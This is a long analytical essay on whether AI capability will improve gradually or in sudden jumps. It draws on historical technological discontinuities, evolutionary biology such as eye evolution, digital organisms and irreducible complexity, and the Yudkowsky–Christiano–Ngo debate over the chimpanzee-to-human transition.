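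AI Impacts found 88 jumps, in 20 of the trends, that were each worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In many cases, the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to be obviously remarkable. Only 14 jumps were both worth more than a century of progress and clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events caused these 14 jumps, since some events affected more than one trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten.

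| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
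| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

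Four of the ten events involve crossing the Atlantic, where a technology had to reach the far side before it could set any record. These are real versions of the village's boats and island. Grace estimates that if the Wright Flyer had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes kept getting faster for another 16 years before one could fly that far without stopping. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made that first nonstop flight about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

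Aeroplanes were already useful before Alcock and Brown flew one nonstop across the Atlantic in 1919. Armies had used them throughout the First World War, and the plane that made the crossing was a modified bomber. Telegraphs had carried messages over land for years before the first transatlantic cable. Both technologies passed a threshold for one use after they had proved valuable in others.

The missile's jump was also predictable. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must gain enough speed at the start to reach its target. Grace calculates that crossing the Atlantic this way takes about 7,000 knots, and the previous record for the crossing was under 300. Anyone who saw rockets gaining speed faster than aeroplanes could have forecast that the first rocket to cross would break the record by a huge margin.

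Several of the other jumps happened because someone decided to build something unusually large. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace could find little reason for this except that its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. Its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years before a company used it to lay the second Atlantic cable. The Paris Gun shot about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile, but its shells were small and it could hit only a target as big as a city.

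The first Atlantic telegraph cable was not very useful either. It took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Yet on AI Impacts' measure of short-message speed, the first cable was a larger advance than the second, which kept working.

### What the base rate can tell a forecaster

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large and clear jump. That figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers mostly looked at cases that they or others already suspected were discontinuous. AI Impacts calls it a loose upper bound. The researchers may have missed some jumps, though, because they examined several trends over only part of their history.

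The choice of curve matters especially for the Great Eastern. If ship size was growing exponentially, the ship was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the sizes of British warships fit a steeper curve, which goes to infinity in the late 1860s. On that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead, although no fleet could have followed that curve for much longer.

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a Wikipedia list not compiled with discontinuities in mind. He examined 50 technologies and judged that 12 (24%) had undergone a big discontinuity. He guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four of the 50 (8%). Although this sample is fairer, his judgements are looser because he mostly relied on encyclopaedia articles and his own impression rather than measuring each trend.

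The chance in any particular year is much smaller. AI Impacts found an average of about one large, clear jump per trend every thousand years. At that rate, a given trend would have about a 2% chance of one over the next 20 years. But ancient trends with few data points pull the average down, and most of the jumps happened after 1800. Sempere estimated a similar yearly rate for technology in general, but guessed that AI had a 30% chance of a large and robust discontinuity at some point. He admitted that he had not reached the 30% figure in a principled way.

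Some commenters on Sempere's essay doubted that these classifications were useful. One argued that a researcher with enough hindsight and enough measures to choose from can make almost anything look continuous, and suggested asking whether the effects were sudden for other people, such as the Aztecs or the Japanese when large foreign ships arrived. This is a fair criticism of using smooth trends to reassure people, because a technology can improve steadily in one place and still arrive suddenly in another, as the villagers' boats would for the people living on the island.

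Grace noticed sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest known temperature for superconduction rose by about 0.4 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace described this pattern as a quick observation that needed checking, but if it holds, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

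AI Impacts separated trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, from trends in product performance, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, which are closer to a product's purpose. The 16 feature trends had 73 of the 88 jumps, an average of 4.6 each, while the six performance trends had only two in total, neither of them large. Six trends are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that progress is smoother in the things people want.

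### Nuclear weapons by weight and by cost

Over about a thousand years before 1945, chemical explosives improved from roughly half the power of TNT to about twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* attributes this jump mainly to the enormous gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the threshold in the chain reaction.

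In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant called it a mistake to explain the suddenness of usable nuclear weapons entirely by the energy that a supercritical mass releases. Building them also required producing enough uranium and plutonium, and a country that had made half the material for its first bomb would have had no weapon.

The jump is much harder to find in cost, because early nuclear weapons were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive energy. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 and an equivalent amount of ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. Building one more early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average cost was about $111,000 per ton with development included.

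The evidence for these prices is weak. The figure for a nuclear bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked a pilot how much his bomb had cost. The prices of TNT and ammonium nitrate don't include the other parts of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts still sees the result as some support for the idea that investment smooths out thresholds in value.

Grace had already found a problem with that explanation in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015). A few years before the first bombs, even physicists generally thought such weapons were impossible, so nobody was putting off building them until they became cheaper. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* likewise concludes that nuclear weapons were already worth building by the time people discovered them.

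An air force ultimately wants to damage targets, so the cost of delivering explosives also matters. Grace pointed out that one aeroplane could deliver a nuclear bomb, while an equivalent attack with ordinary bombs needed many aeroplanes and crews, which seemed to cost much more than the bombs. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that it would have taken 125 B-29 bombers with conventional weapons to do roughly the same damage to Nagasaki. Including delivery costs could therefore restore much of the jump that disappears when one compares only the price of explosives.

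## How does evolution build complex organs from forms that all work?

Under natural selection, variants that leave more offspring in present conditions become more common, regardless of what their descendants might one day become. Natural selection therefore could not have built the Chicago pile, which did nothing useful until it was almost finished. Fermi's team kept stacking graphite because they expected a reactor at the end.

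Harmful variants usually disappear. If half of a large population carries a mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by 1%, fewer than 1% of the population will have it after 500 generations. Neutral mutations can persist by luck, and so can slightly harmful ones, especially in small populations. But every ancestor of every living thing survived long enough to reproduce. Complex organs therefore evolved through a series of viable intermediate forms, meaning stages that worked well enough for the organism to survive, whatever they later led to.

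In *Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin wrote that his theory would "absolutely break down" if anyone found a complex organ that could not have formed through many slight modifications. He said he could find no such case.

### The first stages of an organ

The zoologist St George Mivart thought that natural selection could not explain how useful organs begin. One of his examples was baleen, the rows of fringed plates that some whales use to strain food from seawater. Selection could enlarge the plates once they were big enough to catch something, but Mivart asked how they could have reached that size. Darwin replied in *Miscellaneous Objections to the Theory of Natural Selection*, a chapter he added to the sixth edition of *On the Origin of Species*, by describing a series of living birds with similar plates in their beaks.

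| Bird | Plates on each side of the upper beak | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Common goose | About 27 | Tearing and cropping grass |
| Common duck | About 50 | Sifting, and perhaps crushing food |
| Shoveller duck | 188 | Sifting |

The Egyptian goose comes between the first two. It mostly eats grass, but it also throws water out at the corners of its bill like a duck. Darwin calculated that if a shoveller's head were as long as that of a small baleen whale, its plates would be six inches long, compared with nine inches in the whale.

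Darwin's bird examples show that a series of useful stages is possible. They don't show that whales went through one, and he did not claim that whales once had mouths like ducks. But Mivart had argued that useful early stages were hard even to imagine, and a possible series is enough to answer that argument.

Mivart also asked about flatfish, which lie on one side and have both eyes on the other. He thought moving an eye a small part of the way round the head would be useless or even harmful. Darwin answered that young flatfish lying on the seabed twist the lower eye upwards to see above them, and that their descendants partly inherited the effects of this straining. Biologists have since rejected that kind of inheritance. In 2008 the palaeontologist Matt Friedman provided a better answer when he described fossils of adult flatfish from about 50 million years ago with one eye only part of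 the way round. These fossils show that the stage Mivart doubted did exist, whatever advantage it gave the fish.

He also argued that, in the tiny pincers of starfish and sea urchins, the snapping jaws and the movable stalk would each be useless without the other, and that the two could not have appeared at once. Darwin pointed out that some starfish have pincers that are fixed at the base but still snap. These probably help with defence, as ordinary spines do.

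### An eye in 1,829 steps

Darwin admitted that the evolution of the eye by natural selection seemed absurd at first. He listed simpler eyes in living animals, from patches that only distinguish light from dark to pits that concentrate light without forming an image. His examples left open how long evolution would take to get from one end of the series to the other.

Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated an upper limit on that time. They start with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent layer above and a dark pigment layer below. The patch sinks into a pit, the opening narrows, and a lens forms and comes into focus. At every stage the eye can distinguish finer detail than before.

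"A Pessimistic Estimate of the Time Required for an Eye to Evolve" divides the change from a flat light-sensitive patch to an eye with a lens into 1,829 steps of 1%, such as making the pit 1% deeper. Multiplied together, these steps amount to a change of about 80 million times, equivalent to stretching one millimetre to 80 kilometres. The paper assumes weak selection and little inherited variation, so that a feature changes by only 0.005% per generation. At that rate, each step takes about 199 generations and all 1,829 take about 364,000, which is 364,000 years for a small sea animal that breeds once a year. Even if change were ten times slower, it would take under four million years, and animals with eyes have existed for more than 500 million.

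*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work is a theoretical model, though people often call it a computer simulation. Nilsson and Pelger chose a route along which vision always improves and calculated how long it would take, rather than letting simulated animals find the route. They also assumed that selection favours sharper vision throughout, though an animal with no use for more detail would gain nothing from the next step.

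*Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports preliminary results that support the estimate, but notes that the estimate may be limited because it covers only the eye's geometry. It leaves out the origin of light-sensitive cells and the evolution of a brain that can interpret an image. If the brain had evolved more slowly than the eye, a sharper eye might have been of little use until the brain could interpret the sharper image.

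### Organs that change their use

The eye in this model does the same job throughout and gets better at it, but many organs originally had a different function. In 1982 the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined "exaptation" for a trait that arose for one use, or for none, and later took on a new one.

Feathers are the best-known example. *Sinosauropteryx*, a small dinosaur that lived in China about 125 million years ago, had a coat of simple filaments, but its arms were far too short for flight. The filaments probably kept it warm or helped with display, which suggests that feathers first evolved for something other than flight. If feathers were measured only by how far an animal could fly with them, they would have scored zero for a very long time, even though they were useful throughout.

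Darwin had already described several changes of this kind. Stalked barnacles have two small folds of skin that hold their eggs in place and absorb a little oxygen. He argued that in acorn barnacles the same folds have become large gills. Biologists now think that the swim-bladders that keep fish afloat evolved from lungs. Darwin thought that lungs evolved from swim-bladders, but either way the organ changed its use.

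He also imagined flying fish evolving into animals that could truly fly. He suggested that nobody who saw those animals would guess that their ancestors had lived in the sea and used the first wings to escape from other fish. It would have been just as hard to predict the fliers from the fish. An intermediate form can be useful for millions of years without any sign of what its descendants will do.

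### Evolving a computer program

Fossils seldom show every stage in an organ's evolution, but a computer can record every stage in the evolution of a program. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves. Copying errors cause mutations, and the programs compete for space and for the computing time they need to reproduce.

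The first organism had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Its descendants received extra computing time if they performed any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The easiest operations doubled the rate at which an organism received computing time. The hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and marks every position where they match. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

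They ran the experiment with different sets of rewards.

| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs than those in the first row, about 21 million different ones on average compared with 12 million. There are more than 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so a search with no reward for partial success had almost no chance. Zero successes in 50 runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, still far below 46%.

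Evolving EQU depended on having enough rewarded simpler operations to build on, but no single one was essential. Each of the eight was missing from the immediate parent of the first EQU organism in at least one of the 23 successful populations.

Not every step had to be an improvement. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the line leading to EQU had 111 steps at which a program differed from its parent. Of these, 45 increased reproductive success, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The last mutation before EQU cut reproductive success by more than half, and only two organisms ever had it. The first organism to perform EQU lost that ability when the researchers reversed this mutation. A stage can therefore be much worse than the one before if it survives long enough to produce the next.

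The final step changed one instruction. It gained the 32-fold reward for EQU but lost a fourfold reward for a simpler operation, so the net effect on these rewards was an eightfold gain. A lineage can therefore have working forms throughout and still make a very large jump. But the researchers set the rewards, so the size of this jump is not evidence about nature.

The researchers also expected readers to complain that rewarding simpler operations had biased the experiment toward success. They answered that evolutionary theory requires such rewards, since complex features evolve from simpler ones that are already useful. That is a good defence of the theory. But because the researchers supplied the useful simpler stages, the experiment can't show how often such stages exist in nature or in engineering.

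### Irreducible complexity

In 1996 the biochemist Michael Behe, a supporter of intelligent design, revived Mivart's argument about parts that need each other. He called a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when any one of them is removed. He gave the example of a mousetrap, which catches no mice without its spring. His biological examples included the flagellum, the rotating tail that many bacteria use to swim. Behe argued that such a system could not evolve directly by gradual improvement, because any earlier version missing a part would not have worked.

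EQU meets his definition. The first organism to perform it in the closely studied population had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them left it unable to perform EQU. The ability had nevertheless evolved through small mutations. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler operations, so they had been useful before EQU existed. *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004), a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, called computer models of this kind a thorn in the side of intelligent design's supporters.

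Biologists have explained how a part that is merely helpful at first can become essential as other parts change and come to depend on it. Darwin noted that some fish breathe through gills and also take in air through a second organ. He argued that if the second organ improves until it can do all the breathing, the gills can take on another job or disappear. An animal without gills will die if it loses its lungs, even though its ancestors lived without lungs.

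Lost parts can also hide the steps by which an organ evolved. A mason builds a stone arch over a wooden frame and then takes the frame away. Removing almost any stone would then bring the arch down, and someone who had never seen the frame might conclude that the mason had put every stone in place at once.

Other parts may have had a different function at first. Some of the flagellum's proteins closely resemble those of a smaller structure that certain bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells. Biologists disagree about whether the flagellum evolved from a structure like this or the structure evolved from the flagellum, but the resemblance shows that a subset of such parts can be useful without propelling anything.

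Behe accepted that an indirect route was possible in principle, but thought it became very unlikely as the number of parts grew. The digital organisms weaken that argument, because EQU had dozens of essential parts and still evolved in nearly half the populations. But their environment rewarded many intermediate stages, so the result doesn't settle the question for any particular organ.

The same mistake is easy to make about machines. An office today may stop work when its internet connection fails, but offices did a great deal of work before the internet existed and they reorganised around it. Removing a part from a finished system shows how much that system now depends on the part, but doesn't show how useful earlier systems were without it. This weakens the missing-gear argument wherever its evidence comes from such removals.

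### The two watchmakers

Even if every part of a complex system has a use, putting the parts together may take too long. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) used a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, to explain how intermediate stages save time. Both make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them by telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten of the larger groups into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current group.

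Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs 111 groups for each watch, but he has a 90% chance of completing each one on the first attempt.

Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. But he counted the work in each group Hora completes as only about five parts, when each group takes ten. If we count every attempt to add a part, Tempus needs about 2.3 million attempts per watch and Hora about 1,170, so the ratio is closer to 2,000. Tempus's disadvantage depends heavily on how often the telephone interrupts him. If the chance of interruption were 0.1%, he would need only about 1,720 attempts and Hora about 1,120.

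Simon concluded that complex systems evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms. But the ten-part groups that his watchmaker Hora assembles are stable without being useful, since a customer can't tell the time with one. A designer can set such groups aside as long as they hold together, whereas every intermediate form in the evolution of an organism has to be alive.

Simon extended the idea to human problem-solving with the example of a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tried combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If a faulty lock clicked whenever one dial reached the right setting, the thief could solve the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts. Each click would show progress, even though the safe would stay shut until every dial was right. Fermi's neutron count similarly showed progress on the Chicago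 pile. A designer can therefore get through a long series of useless stages if something measurable shows that each is closer to the goal.

### What carries over to designers

In the 2008 post that named the missing-gear argument, Yudkowsky pointed out that an evolved lineage cannot literally have had a missing gear. A machine is missing a gear when someone removes it from a mechanism built around it, but no animal's ancestor was a later animal with a part removed. He still thought a few final changes might have made our ancestors much more intelligent, just as one changed instruction gave a digital organism EQU.

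His point rules out a useless stage in an animal's ancestry, but it gives little evidence of how common useless stages are among possible designs. Evolution can produce an organ only through a series of viable forms, so every organ biologists study comes from a lineage in which the intermediate forms worked. This would be true even if most possible complex designs had no such route.

Darwin gave an example of a form that evolution had no workable route to. The geologist Charles Lyell asked why the seals around many remote islands with no native land mammals had not evolved to live on land. Darwin replied that a seal would first have to become a land predator, and there would be nothing on the island for it to hunt. Its land-living descendants might eventually have done well, but the intermediate animals would have starved.

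Designers can fund an intermediate stage that could not survive on its own. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, most of it before there was a working bomb. Engineers can also copy a part from an unrelated machine or start a design over. The evolutionary rule that every stage must survive therefore doesn't apply to them, so the evolutionary record can't show that a path to general intelligence must include useful intermediate systems.

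Developers face a milder version of the rule because they need continued funding. If a project takes ten years to produce anything and has a 20% chance of losing its funding each year, it has only an 11% chance of finishing without a break. Like Hora, its developers lose less when interrupted if they leave behind stable pieces, such as published methods and working software, that the next group can use.

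People's goals may also matter more than their foresight. One argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* is that evolution is weak evidence about whether AI will improve gradually, because selection was not optimising for the performance people now care about. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps…?*, an online discussion of whether small changes could help animals build up culture, expected continuous progress even from developers with no more foresight than evolution, provided they kept judging AI systems by usefulness. The commenter also thought greater understanding could make jumps more likely, since it leads to fundamental insights, as it did with nuclear weapons. If so, people's ability to plan ahead makes evolution's gradual record a worse guide to AI.

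Current AI development combines both kinds of process. Developers plan years ahead, but training a neural network, like evolution, relies on partial success. Developers who reward a network only for completing a very hard task can run into the same problem as the 50 populations that never evolved EQU, so they often start with easier tasks or reward progress towards the hard one. A network trained this way will probably acquire simpler abilities on the way to harder ones, but people won't necessarily pay for those simpler abilities.

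Exaptation carries over more directly to AI. Companies developed graphics chips largely for video games, and researchers later found that they were also very good at training neural networks. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind GPT-4, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation between languages. Both were useful before anyone built a chatbot with them. But gamers' spending on graphics chips in 2005 was no more useful for predicting when such a chatbot would arrive than dinosaurs' feathers would have been for predicting when birds would fly.

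## Does the step from apes to humans count against gradual usefulness?

Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives. Tetsuro Matsuzawa's *Primate Memory* dates their last common ancestor to between five and seven million years ago and gives the difference in their DNA as 1.2%. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and fish for termites with sticks.

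Yudkowsky uses the contrast between chimpanzees and humans to argue that an AI system can be close to general intelligence in design and still have very little effect. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the impact. He noted that no other primate drives with only ten times the human accident rate, and that no chimpanzees build spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. If AI development went the same way, the last systems before AGI might be almost useless for office work.

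*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* argues similarly from anatomy. Chimpanzee and human brains have the same main structures, and humans have no extra module for engineering. The main visible difference is that the human brain is three or four times larger. It grew gradually, so a long series of small improvements seems to have carried human ancestors past a threshold where intelligence became much more useful.

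### How different are the brains?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's an estimated 28 billion, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) gives a range of 61 to 99 billion for the human total, or 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee estimate.

Total neuron counts can also be misleading. Elephants have far more neurons than people, but *The elephant brain in numbers* finds that very few of them are in the cerebral cortex, the outer part of the brain, which people rely on for language and planning.

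| Species | Neurons in the whole brain (billions) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 | 16 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 | 8 |
| Gorilla | 33 | 9 |
| African elephant | 257 | 5.6 |

Humans are estimated to have only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, and the number varies widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) cites three studies in which the highest count was at least double the lowest. In one of them the lowest was 7.2 billion, slightly below the chimpanzee estimate. Some of this spread may be measurement error, but if the counts are roughly right, the number of cortical neurons can't by itself explain why people talk and chimpanzees don't.

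Evidence on brain growth supports the idea that a small change could produce a human-sized brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) finds that the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate and is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* (2021) attributes the human brain's size mainly to fast growth that continues from the womb into early infancy, caused by changes in how a few regulatory genes work.

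But the human brain differs from the chimpanzee brain in wiring as well as size. *Evolutionary Convergence of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Marmosets and Humans* (2025) reports distinctive human wiring in several regions, including parts of the frontal and temporal cortex. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (2025) argues that such connections are a better guide to behaviour than size or neuron counts.

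Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also thought that most of the difference lay in how the brain processes information. The size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so he argued that evolution would probably have produced modern humans much sooner if an early ancestor's brain had only needed to be four times larger.

He drew a further conclusion from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go elsewhere in the body. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so better designs had apparently made extra brain tissue more useful. Improvements in an AI system's design and size might reinforce each other in the same way, though he admitted that the fossil record gives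 very little idea of how strongly.

AI developers have already made much larger increases in size. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable values in a network, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in four years, or about five successive fourfold increases. The models improved a great deal, but they did not go from doing almost nothing to doing nearly everything people can do. Parameters aren't neurons, and a threshold may lie further on, but the comparison is evidence against expecting an ape-to-human jump from any given fourfold increase.

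### The species in between

Chimpanzees and humans have been evolving for the same length of time since their common ancestor, so a chimpanzee isn't an earlier version of a human. Every species between that ancestor and modern humans has died out. If those species had survived, the gap between chimpanzees and humans would look much less empty.

| Approximate date | Species | Typical brain volume | Technology |
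|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million years ago | Earliest human relatives | 350 ml | No known stone tools |
| 3 million years ago | *Australopithecus* | 450 ml | Perhaps simple stone tools |
| 1.5 million years ago | *Homo erectus* | 900 ml | Hand axes |
| 30,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* | 1,500 ml | Needles, beads and cave paintings |
| Today | *Homo sapiens* | 1,350 ml | Nuclear reactors |

*Homo erectus* was a very successful intermediate form that spread across much of Africa and Asia and lasted for well over a million years. But it would have been no help on Fermi's team, so Yudkowsky's point holds in part, because a long series of successful animals can have almost no value for a particular job.

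Palaeontologists disagree about how smoothly the brain grew. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024), Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues find that most of the growth happened within species and accelerated in more recent ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (2023) instead emphasises long periods without change. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) places *Australopithecus* on the same line relating brain size to body size as other apes, with a steep upturn when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago. Even so, on average, brain volume took more than three million years to double.

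Technology has not followed brain size closely. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 ml, yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024) credits it with sophisticated tools. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) notes that human brains have shrunk over roughly the past 10,000 years. People invented farming, writing and nuclear reactors during that time.

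People whose ancestors separated more than 50,000 years ago can all learn nuclear physics, so the necessary abilities probably existed before then. A baby born at that time and raised today could presumably become a physicist. The last step, from cave paintings to nuclear reactors, therefore needed little or no change in the brain.

### What was evolution selecting for?

Christiano does not dispute that humans have had vastly more effect than chimpanzees, but he thinks this is weak evidence about AI. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he points out that natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that could do science, design technology or accumulate culture. Chimpanzees depend on other abilities that overlap only partly with these, so simple changes might make them much better at science.

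Natural selection also acts mostly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on what they know, even if the practice eventually lets their species take over the world.

Christiano expects progress to be continuous in whatever a process is optimising and possibly abrupt in everything else. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gave the example of a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to study relativity. Years of mathematical practice help the student learn algebra unusually fast, so their skill in it would jump without a matching jump in physics.

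Christiano argues that usefulness should rise more steadily in AI than it did in evolution, because AI developers will be trying to make useful systems. An AI system might then do a lot of valuable work while its general intelligence was no better than an ape's. He has even suggested that something only as smart as a crow might outcompete people at science if engineers had designed it for that.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. Selection for making hand axes and outwitting other people produced a brain that could later learn physics, chemistry and metallurgy. There were too few genetic changes for each field to have its own. He argued that some fairly small change to an ape's brain must therefore open up many fields at once, and that AI developers might find something like it.

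The step from apes to humans is a good reply to anyone who thinks such a change is impossible, but it is weaker as a forecast of what AI developers will build just before they reach general intelligence. A very general design may differ only slightly from a nearly useless one, yet developers could reach it from another similar design that already does valuable work. Yudkowsky accepted that the curve should look at least somewhat different if people are aiming for generality, and that neural networks had succeeded in some fields by a different route, learning shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data. He doubted, however, that these shallower systems would transform the economy before somebody found the deeper kind of generality. Human evolution is weak evidence about which would happen first, because it never produced the shallower systems.

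### Could chimpanzees have had more culture?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He estimated a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. He counted a change as simple if moderate selection for early forms of culture could produce it in, say, 100,000 years, a small fraction of the time since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

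Ngo considered three explanations for why chimpanzees lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching. He called his probabilities very rough.

| Main explanation | Probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful to a species with weaker general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise suddenly |
| Natural selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | Progress could be steadier if developers aim for usefulness |
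| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without stronger general and social skills | 15% | Developers could add some abilities quickly once others were in place |

Culture might suddenly become useful as animals get better at copying each other. Suppose everyone who knows a skill tries to teach it to one other individual, who learns it 90% of the time. On average, ten individuals will ever know the skill, including its inventor. If learners succeed 95% of the time, the average is twenty. The same sum gives the average number of neutrons in a chain in Fermi's pile.

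If each individual who has the skill teaches two pupils, there is a real threshold at a 50% chance of each pupil learning it. At 45%, the skill reaches an average of ten individuals and then dies out. At 55%, it has about a one-in-three chance of lasting indefinitely, provided there are always new pupils.

A commenter objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others. Animals might copy well enough to preserve fishing long before they could preserve house-building, so their stock of skills could grow gradually even if each skill had a sharp threshold. Ngo thought this was a good point, but added that accurate copying matters more when one skill depends on another.

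Selection may have held back culture in apes because culture requires more than one individual. The first animal to talk would have had nobody to talk to, and listeners might have deceived or exploited a speaker who shared useful information. Ngo was not fully convinced by this argument, because some altruistic behaviour has overcome similar obstacles by starting among relatives. But he found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

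He also proposed a thought experiment in which breeders start with monkeys and, in every generation, choose those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano's argument implies that this progress would be much more continuous than it was in human history. Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting a jump similar to the one humans made.

### Might developers overlook something just as important?

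Ngo gave only a 30% chance that developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He doubted that anyone who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted how much cultural learning could achieve. AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before. Many dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* described the limits of simple ones.

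Growing computing power could make a discovery cause a larger jump in capability the later it comes. Suppose existing methods score 10 however much computing they use, while an undiscovered method scores one point per unit of computing. Finding it when developers have 20 units would double the score, but finding it when they have 1,000 would raise the score a hundredfold. Ngo thought this pattern had become more plausible as researchers relied less on specialised knowledge, though he was very uncertain. If more computing can instead substitute for a missing insight, steady growth in computing would make progress smoother.

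Developers may also fail to train for what they want. Tasks that are easy to measure are the easiest to reward, so developers may train on those and hope the resulting abilities carry over to other work. Usefulness would then be partly a side effect of training, as science was of human evolution, and Christiano's reason for expecting usefulness to rise steadily would be weaker.

One commenter combined Ngo's two estimates and calculated that Christiano's argument has only a 15% chance of being right, if it needs both answers to be yes and the answers are independent. Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He explained that after several layers of argument, he was no longer confident that these were the right questions.

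In a footnote, Ngo gave a reason to expect fairly continuous usefulness even if developers overlook big ideas. An animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive, but people can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities. An ape that could plan a harvest but couldn't plant seeds would go hungry. A program that writes well but gets facts wrong can still save time for a journalist who checks its work.

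### Knowledge that outlives the learner

If humans had the necessary brains more than 50,000 years before they built the first reactor, accumulated knowledge must explain much of what they can now do. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) tries to estimate how much faster culture works than genetic evolution. He assumes that a brain makes two small learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most animals, nearly all of this learning is lost at death. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000, the next generation inherits the equivalent of more than 100,000 updates in the time genetic evolution takes one step.

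This calculation treats a moment of learning as equal to a generation of natural selection, which is very crude. But even if the answer is too high by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be 100 times faster.

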